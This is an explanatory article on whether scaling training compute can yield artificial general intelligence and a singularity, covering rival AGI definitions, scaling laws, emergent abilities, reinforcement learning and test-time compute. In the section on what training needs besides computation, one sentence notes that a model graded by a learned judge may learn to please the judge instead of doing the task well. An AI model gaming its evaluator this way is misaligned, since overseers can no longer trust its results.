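# Whether training with more computation can produce artificial general intelligence, and what the singularity would require

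## What general intelligence, computational training and the singularity mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess or only recognises faces. The technological singularity is an older and looser name for a time when machines improve so fast that growth runs away, or at least becomes impossible to foresee. AGI concerns what a machine can do, while the singularity concerns how fast progress goes, though people often discuss them as if the first would immediately set off the second. The companies that build the largest AI systems train them by running enormous amounts of arithmetic over enormous amounts of data, and they have kept increasing both over the past decade. Much of the argument about AGI is about whether further increases will be enough to produce it.

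### How developers train a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of parameters and sometimes trillions. They take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each turned into a list of numbers.

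Training starts from random parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how to change each parameter to make that token more likely, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, most of them written by people. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them (by checking a sum or running code, for example), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers then normally freeze the parameters, so conversations with users don't change the network. At least one definition of AGI depends on whether a network can change through use.

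Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, pretraining a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers use "compute" to mean both such totals and the hardware that performs the operations.

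### Rival definitions of AGI

The amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), does not establish whether it is generally intelligent, and researchers do not agree on what would. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Forecasts depend heavily on which one is used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116.

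The most abstract definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over every computable environment μ that gives rewards, and V is the agent's expected reward in each one. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds K. The score is also continuous, with no threshold at which general intelligence begins. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, keeps the score as theoretical background but defines AGI in words, as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The report describes current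 models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to meet that standard.

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in 2019 against measuring intelligence by performance, because a system's skill at a task may reflect the vast practice its makers gave it. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience, and built the ARC-AGI puzzles to test for it. By this definition, a model that needs a million examples to learn what a child learns from three would rate poorly, however high its final score.

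Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, returned to defining AGI by performance, but divided it into levels. These range from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "Superhuman", and a separate scale measures how widely the ability extends. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI, the lowest level, and said that no system had yet reached Competent AGI, the level that fits most people's idea of AGI.

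OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Judging whether AI meets this description would also require evidence that it can replace workers in whole occupations, which exam scores do not provide.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a numerical measure based on the tests that psychologists use on people. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten parts worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of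 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, of 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full 10% in mathematics but nothing for long-term memory storage, where its frozen parameters are a disadvantage. The paper presents the score as a measure of human-level AI, not of economic value, so a high score would not predict automation. The equal weights are also a choice, and they mean that a system unable to remember the previous day could still score 90%.

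Four months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. According to Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, they first say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or superhuman ability. They then look for evidence in three tiers, much as people judge one another. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, the next is expert work such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that leading language models have met the lower two, and that nobody should demand the third of a machine, since very few humans meet it.

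Memory accounts for much of the difference between this yes and the 57% for GPT-5. Chen and colleagues count "instant learning" among the demands that industry makes for profit and that nobody makes of a person. But Hendrycks and colleagues ask for less, such as remembering a shopping list or the name of a new acquaintance the next day. Ordinary adults do that all the time, so it is hard to dismiss as a commercial demand. However, people with severe amnesia can lose the ability to form new memories and still reason, converse and do well on intelligence tests, and few people would say they had lost their general intelligence. More testing would not settle whether a machine in the same condition has general intelligence.

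In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against the rival definitions. The claim held only where AGI means superior performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under the levels of Morris and colleagues, the ten-part score and Chollet's learning efficiency, and the result under the economic definition was inconclusive. One author did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems have since surpassed the ARC-AGI results in those sources. The exercise is therefore more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. It shows that the statement "AGI is here" conveys little unless the speaker specifies a definition.

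Genewein and colleagues define AGI as an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical person, which is the most convenient definition for the questions that follow. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. For Genewein and colleagues, this means a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in a tenth of the time.

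### Three readings of "purely computational training"

Someone who asks whether purely computational training could produce AGI may only want to know whether a computer could, in principle, be intelligent at all. Philosophers argued over this long before anyone trained a large network. Answering yes doesn't imply that any particular method would work. If a computer could in theory simulate a brain neuron by neuron, machine intelligence is possible, but next-token prediction might still never produce it.

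Most people in the industry mean the stronger claim that known training methods will produce general intelligence if given enough compute and data. This claim, called the scaling hypothesis, is an empirical one about existing techniques, and it could be false even if machine intelligence is possible.

"Purely computational" can also mean training without human data. The best-known precedent is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and surpassed the earlier version that had learned partly from human games. But every game of Go ends with a clear winner, and most of what people do has no such clear measure of success. Genewein and colleagues think that data which models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world might relieve a shortage of good human text. Today's language models are a poor test of whether computation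 can replace human data, because they are pretrained on human writing before they train on their own outputs.

People often switch between these readings in the middle of an argument. A proof that brains are physical systems supports the possibility of machine intelligence, but not the scaling hypothesis. A list of puzzles that language models fail may count against the scaling hypothesis, but it is not evidence that computers cannot think.

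Sarma and colleagues further divide the scaling hypothesis into two questions: whether the present trend of gains from more compute will continue, and whether that trend leads to general intelligence. The answers can differ. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, might hold for many more years while the models still lack something that general intelligence needs. Or the trend might lead toward general intelligence, but the money or data might run out first. Language models drafted most of the review and the RAND team checked it, so its facts should be treated with care, though this hardly affects the distinction between the two questions.

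The two questions also call for different evidence. Falling error at larger scale helps show whether the trend will continue, but reveals little about where it leads, because believers and sceptics both expect benchmark scores to keep rising. Sarma and colleagues would instead look at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, cause and effect, and long multi-step tasks. They admit that nobody yet has a reliable way to tell real generalisation from very good interpolation between training examples. They also describe a stronger sceptical view, that current systems lack what AGI needs and cannot invent the designs that would supply it. If the second claim is wrong, scaling could still reach AGI indirectly, by producing models good enough to find a better method.

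### Four senses of "singularity"

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's argument starts from a machine already well above human level, so it does not cover what a human-level machine would do.

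Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He used it for the point when minds greater than human exist and, he argued, the models people use to think about the future stop working. He expected the technology for it within thirty years, and thought it could also come about through routes other than AI, such as enhancing human minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used the word for a period of very rapid technological change that would transform human life. He dated it to 2045 by extrapolating exponential trends, especially in computing.

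The mathematical sense of "singularity" is stricter than any of these. If a quantity x grows in proportion to its size, so that dx/dt = kx, it grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals and staying finite at every date. If the growth rate itself rises in proportion to x, so that dx/dt = kx², the growth is hyperbolic. Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − kt), which goes to infinity at t = 1/k, and that date is the singularity. With k at 0.1 a year, the quantity doubles after five years, again after another two and a half, and again after another one and a quarter, with all the remaining doublings before the end of year ten.

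Genewein and colleagues note that only hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite at a finite date if nothing intervened, has a true singularity, although people commonly use the word for any very fast take-off. In this loose sense, it means a period of change too fast to foresee. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect some limit to bend the curve into an S well before the critical date. The practical question is how far progress would get before it slowed.

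### Why either could come without the other

AGI could arrive without a singularity following. One reason is that research tends to get harder as it advances. Genewein and colleagues describe two exponential processes that work against each other. AI adds research effort, while each further advance requires more effort than the last. Small differences between the two rates decide the outcome in the long run, and they are very hard to measure at the start. A weaker reason is that the typical person cannot do advanced AI research, so a system that barely matched a typical person on most tasks might add little to it. This reason is weaker because Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things already, and developers could run a great many copies of it.

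Sarma and colleagues report a "persistent bottleneck" view, on which a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research and development from superintelligence, because the need for more hardware, data or theoretical insight would slow progress. Critics answer that very capable systems would find ways around such obstacles. Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI would stall near the human level, because software can be sped up and copied exactly, including its memories. A slow climb to superintelligence over several decades would be neither an intelligence explosion in Good's sense nor a singularity in the mathematical sense, even if it eventually made the future impossible to predict, as Vinge expected.

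Runaway AI progress could also begin before AGI exists, and would presumably produce AGI if it continued. AI research draws on a limited set of skills, including writing code, designing experiments and reading results. A model that is poor at hearing and vision, and that forgets each day's work unless software keeps notes for it, would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test for AGI but might still do most of that research. Sarma and colleagues therefore list the automation of nearly all AI research as a separate threshold, and describe how a feedback loop could accelerate inside a laboratory before it had much effect on the wider economy.

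Weak forms of the loop may already exist. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that current models are improving the training data of their successors. But help with research is far from runaway progress. If each advance takes more effort than the one before, as Sarma and colleagues caution, a rising share of automated work may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

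## How training turns computation and data into ability

Developers use computation to pretrain a language model and then to train it with reinforcement learning, and the finished model uses computation whenever it produces an answer. Researchers can forecast fairly well how much a model's prediction error will fall with more computation in pretraining. The gains from more computation in reinforcement learning or in answering are less certain, and it is even harder to predict which abilities a given amount of computation will produce.

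### Pretraining on text

The purpose of pretraining is to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61, 25% gives 1.39, and 100% gives zero. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that had learned nothing and guessed evenly among them would have an average loss of about 10.8. Large models bring the average down to about 2, which is the loss from guessing evenly among about seven tokens.

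The method for lowering the loss is gradient descent. For every parameter, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It gets all of these slopes, which together make up the gradient, in one backward pass through the network, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output to the input. It then moves each parameter a small step against its slope:

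θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step and usually shrinks during training. Running text forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, which gives the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

In 2022, for example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). The gradient was averaged over 1.5 million tokens at a time, and later over 3 million, so every parameter was adjusted several hundred thousand times. The training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in all.

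The model learns whatever lowers the loss, without anyone specifying which facts or rules of grammar it should learn. For example, knowing that Paris is in France helps it predict sentences about Paris. Pretraining therefore gives a model very broad knowledge. But a pretrained model only continues a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation may be wrong or useless.

### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. When they divided the computation well between size and data, each tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide, made little difference. Hoffmann and colleagues later put the relationship in this form:

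L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to more than 400 training runs, and their values would be different for other text or another vocabulary.

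Hoffmann and colleagues first published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, N^α is about 4,870 and D^β is about 2,520. The size penalty is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083, and the data penalty is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes a hundred times the computation. It reduces the penalties to 0.038 and 0.086 and the loss to 1.81.

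A hundredfold increase in computation therefore removes half of the avoidable loss, and another hundredfold would remove about half of what was left. The first increase raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token from about 14% to about 16%. More parameters without more data would soon stop helping, since even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85.

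The two teams disagreed mainly about how to divide added computation between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of it should go into size, with N growing as the 0.73 power of compute. With ten times the computation, they would make the model about 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the difference to the learning rate. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its runs and read off losses partway through, before the learning rate had fallen as far as it should by the end of a run. Those losses were too high, so short training runs looked worse than they were, which biased the result towards larger models. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and the best split appears to shift somewhat with scale.

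Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, which used about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla did better on almost everything they measured, though they acknowledged that they had compared only one pair of large models.

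The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. The published constants matched the points poorly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and Hoffmann's two other methods also pointed to about 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the match worse. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which bring the best ratio back to about 20. They change the worked example as follows.

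| | Published constants, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Published constants, ten times both | Corrected constants, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Corrected constants, ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data penalty | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

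The totals differ by only a few hundredths, but they lead to different expectations about the far future. The published constants give 1.81 for the larger model, slightly below the corrected floor of 1.82, so under the corrected constants no amount of computation would reach 1.81. That gap is smaller than the standard error of the floor estimate, which is 0.03. A formula can fit every model anyone has trained and still leave it unclear how much improvement remains.

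Researchers have not settled on the formula either. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data, and it fits better than Hoffmann's in most of the paper's comparisons. For the most distant extrapolations, its advantage ranges from slight to very large, depending on which training runs go into the fit.

Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more tokens costs more to train than a larger model with the same loss, but each answer costs less to produce.

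### Lower loss and new abilities

The loss is an average over the tokens in a body of text, and few of them test anything difficult. A model can lower its average by getting better at names and common phrases without getting any better at algebra. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large text collection called the Pile, including the part containing mathematics problems. It also did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, but it did worse on college mathematics and formal logic. Lower loss was a good guide to overall improvement, but not to which subjects would improve.

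Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If such abilities are common, a smooth scaling law is a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do, and it is hard to rule out that a missing part of general intelligence might appear with the next increase in scale.

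Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-token answer and a marker gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. When p is 50%, the score is 0.1%, which looks like complete inability. At 80% the score is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. So steady improvement on single tokens looks like a sudden leap when only whole answers are scored. Tokens in a real answer aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduced the published curves well.

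"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability result from how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of having to be perfect, the jumps became smooth improvement. Adding more test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance, which shorter tests had missed. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model put the most probability on the right option.

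For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the scoring method with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve when the model has learned nothing about the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A and a model that always spreads it evenly over four options are both right a quarter of the time, but the second has half the squared error. A smooth Brier curve may therefore hide a real jump in the ability to tell right options from wrong ones.

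Other evidence also suggests the scoring explanation is incomplete. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on small networks that learned addition from different random starting parameters. On sums longer than those in training, the networks fell into separate clusters of better and worse performers. The clusters remained when a continuous score replaced the all-or-nothing one, so the scoring threshold alone did not create them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during training.

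Schaeffer's argument is a strong reason to distrust a sudden jump on a single test, but it is less reassuring for anyone forecasting abilities. Some tasks, such as writing a working program or a valid proof, only have value when every step is right. For these tasks, the jump in fully correct answers is what matters to users, however smoothly the individual steps improved.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

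For reinforcement learning in mathematics, the developer collects problems with known answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. Training then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

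Reinforcement learning uses far more computation for each piece of feedback than pretraining does, because the model gets one score, right or wrong, for a whole attempt rather than a correction at every token. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a model made 16 attempts at each problem, with up to about 14,000 tokens of working and solution per attempt. Models trained this way learn to pursue correct answers and to use much longer working, where a pretrained model would tend to lose track of the problem.

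The amounts of computation were small at first. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model of 2025, at 3.75% of the computation used in its pretraining. OpenAI increased its own use more than tenfold between o1 and o3, its first two generations of reasoning models. To learn what further increases would bring, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on experiments and fitted an S-shaped curve:

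R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

In this formula, R is the share of test problems that the model solves after an amount C of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. A and B are unrelated to the constants of the same names in the scaling law for pretraining.

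When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, the curve closely predicted the next 50,000. In these experiments, the ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while several other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover these experiments, notes that the larger of two models in the study matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

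These results give evidence both for and against the claim that more computation is enough. Extra computation eventually achieves almost nothing if the model, method and problems stay fixed, but developers can change all three. The predictions also cover only held-out problems of the same kind as those in training, so they don't show how far the skill carries over to other work. Results on a separate mathematics contest improved along with the training score, but that contest also tested mathematics with checkable answers.

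### Test-time compute and its cost

A trained model can also improve its answers by writing out more working before it replies. Each token takes about two FLOP per parameter, because the network runs only forwards. For a model of Chinchilla's size, 10,000 tokens of working would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so about 420 million such answers would use as much computation as its training did. The model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so it doesn't learn from the working and has to repeat it next time unless someone saves the result.

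In November 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that relying on reinforcement learning will make further progress expensive. He started from charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest, giving the model 100 times as much test-time compute (the computation it uses while answering) raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. Ord found a similar pattern when comparing o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5. Ten times as much reinforcement learning improved results about as much as three times as much test-time compute.

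Developers could afford such poor returns because they had been spending very little on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that it had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord concluded that after another jump or two in reinforcement learning, most further gains would have to come from letting models work longer on each task, which makes every use more expensive. He also guessed that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

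That last figure combines several rough estimates, and much of the evidence behind it comes from one company's charts. The 10,000-fold figure also describes the methods of 2024 and 2025. Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling by changing numerical precision, which suggests that the trade-off between computation used in training and computation used while working isn't fixed. Even so, their S-shaped curve supports Ord's basic point that any single method runs into diminishing returns.

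Falling prices weaken his argument about cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four a year. At that rate, in a little over three years, a task that needs 100 times as much computation would cost what the original task costs today. Actual prices for reaching a given test score have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year in the studies they cite, though competition between sellers accounts for some of that.

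Frontier models also kept improving after Ord wrote. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, and draft patches for nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux operating system. They say work at this level is possible today only at steep cost, much as Ord expected. Developers keep most details of their training confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger models, better methods or more working time.

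### What training needs besides computation

People supply most of what a language model learns from. Kaplan's team built its dataset from web pages linked on Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users, so thousands of people in effect filtered the data without knowing it. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 45% of their training text from general web pages and 30% from books, and they went over Wikipedia more than three times but used only part of their news collection. These choices affect what a model learns, but the FLOP count doesn't reflect them. Larger models also need more text. By Hoffmann's estimates, a compute-optimal model with ten trillion parameters would need more than 200 trillion tokens, and it's unclear whether that much good text exists.

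Reinforcement learning replaces some of this text with tasks, but people usually have to build those as well. Khatri and colleagues made repeated passes through a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. A program can check the answers to such problems, and it can check computer code by running tests. No program can simply check a legal argument or a business plan, so developers rely on human judges or on another model trained to imitate them. The model being trained may then learn to please the judge instead of doing the task well.

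Better algorithms also contribute to ability. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, on the corrected constants, a model with Chinchilla's proportions could reach the loss that the formula gives for Gopher with about half of Gopher's computation, just by dividing the budget differently. According to Genewein and colleagues, many such improvements, most of them small, have cut the computation needed by a factor of about three each year in both image recognition and language. They also cite a 2025 estimate, based on a wider range of benchmarks, of a recent factor of about six a year.

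Multiplying training compute by these gains gives effective compute, which is the computation older methods would have needed to get the same result. Genewein and colleagues multiply a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware per dollar by a 2.5-fold increase in spending and a threefold gain in algorithms, and round the result of 11.25 down to about ten times a year. With the sixfold estimate for algorithms, the product would be 22.5. Over five years, using the sixfold estimate instead of the threefold one makes the forecast 32 times larger.

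Effective compute is a useful summary, but it counts a better method as if it were additional computation. A better method may do something that the old one could not do at any scale, in which case no amount of computation with the old method is equivalent. The measure also tends to make it hard to see where the growth comes from. A forecast that relies on effective compute growing tenfold a year assumes both that computation will increase and that researchers, or AI systems helping them, will keep finding improvements.

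### AlphaZero and training without human data

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest case of computation replacing human data. It extended the method of AlphaGo Zero from Go to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its network takes a position as input, gives a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. Starting from random parameters, AlphaZero played against itself. Before each move, it used the network to guide a search through possible continuations, which usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After the game, training adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had favored and the final result. The improved network then guided a better search in the next game.

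Within a day of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero surpassed the strongest chess and shogi programs, which relied heavily on human expertise. People often cite it as an example of what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods which exploit computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge.

People still designed the algorithm and supplied the rules. The rules determined who had won and let AlphaZero play as many games as its chips could handle, against an opponent that was always at its own level. Outside games, the closest equivalent is reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can also judge the results. Even there, a language model starts with pretraining on human text, which AlphaZero didn't need. Two players making random moves in a board game will still sometimes produce a winner, so training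 can start from random play. A network writing random tokens would almost never solve a hard mathematics problem, and if every attempt fails, training has no better attempt to reinforce. Pretraining makes some of the early attempts succeed.

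## Reasons to think that prediction at scale can produce general intelligence

More computation reliably lowers a model's prediction error, but it isn't obvious why lower prediction error should lead to general intelligence. People have argued for this connection using physics, the theory of ideal prediction, experiments on small networks, the history of AI and estimates of the brain's computing power. Some of these arguments support much weaker conclusions than people draw from them.

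### The brain as a physical system

People are generally intelligent, and their intelligence comes from physical processes in the brain. If a computer can simulate those processes closely enough, some program would behave as intelligently as a person. The premise most open to dispute is that computers can simulate the relevant physics. Genewein and colleagues describe a widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. They note one well-known dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could reproduce.

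The simulation wouldn't need to copy every molecule. Brains keep working even when neurons misfire and cells die, so very fine details probably don't matter. The conclusion concerns only behaviour, so it isn't affected by the Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether a program that gives the right answers also understands them.

However, the argument proves only that such a program exists. A perfect chess program exists too, since it could work through every possible game, but no computer could finish the calculation. Even a program that is easy to run may be impossible to find by training. For any encrypted file, there is a very short program that opens it, because the program only has to enter the password. Gradient descent would never find that program, because a nearly correct password works no better than a random one, which leaves no slope to follow.

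Reaching general intelligence is presumably less all-or-nothing than guessing a password, since evolution got there through small changes that each had to be good enough to survive. But evolution worked on whole animals living in the world, over hundreds of millions of years. Its success shows that a gradual route exists, but not whether predicting text is one.

### Ideal prediction

The link between prediction and compression gives a more specific reason for optimism. Any program that predicts text can also compress it. If the program gives the next token a probability p, a standard coding method can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so more predictable tokens take up less space. The loss of 1.94 in the earlier Chinchilla example equals 2.8 bits per token. Very good compression often depends on finding the rule that produced the data. For example, a million digits of π would fill a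 book, but a program a few lines long can calculate them.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff used this idea to define an ideal predictor. Imagine running every possible program and keeping only those whose output begins with the data seen so far, x. Each remaining program p gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(p), and the weights add up to:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The predicted probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb)/M(x), the share of the weight held by programs that print b next. For example, the programs "repeat 01 forever" and "print 01010101, then only ones" both fit the sequence 01010101. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first's.

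This method, called Solomonoff induction, is general because it assumes nothing about the subject. Suppose a program 1,000 bits long generates the data. That program contributes at least 2^(−1000) to the sum at every stage, so the predictor's total loss never exceeds 1,000 bits, however long the data continues. Its predictions must eventually become almost perfect, whether the data describes planets, music or prices.

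Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action with an agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and updates the weights as observations arrive. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. It explores without separate instructions because learning about an environment tends to raise later rewards. No agent can score higher on the Legg–Hutter measure, which is average performance over all computable tasks.

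Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining is a limited approximation of this ideal, because a large network trained on very diverse text also learns to compress whatever data it is given. If ideal prediction combined with planning is generally intelligent, and scaling brings networks closer to ideal prediction, then scaling should bring them closer to general intelligence. They say these arguments lend the approach some support but are neither complete nor conclusive.

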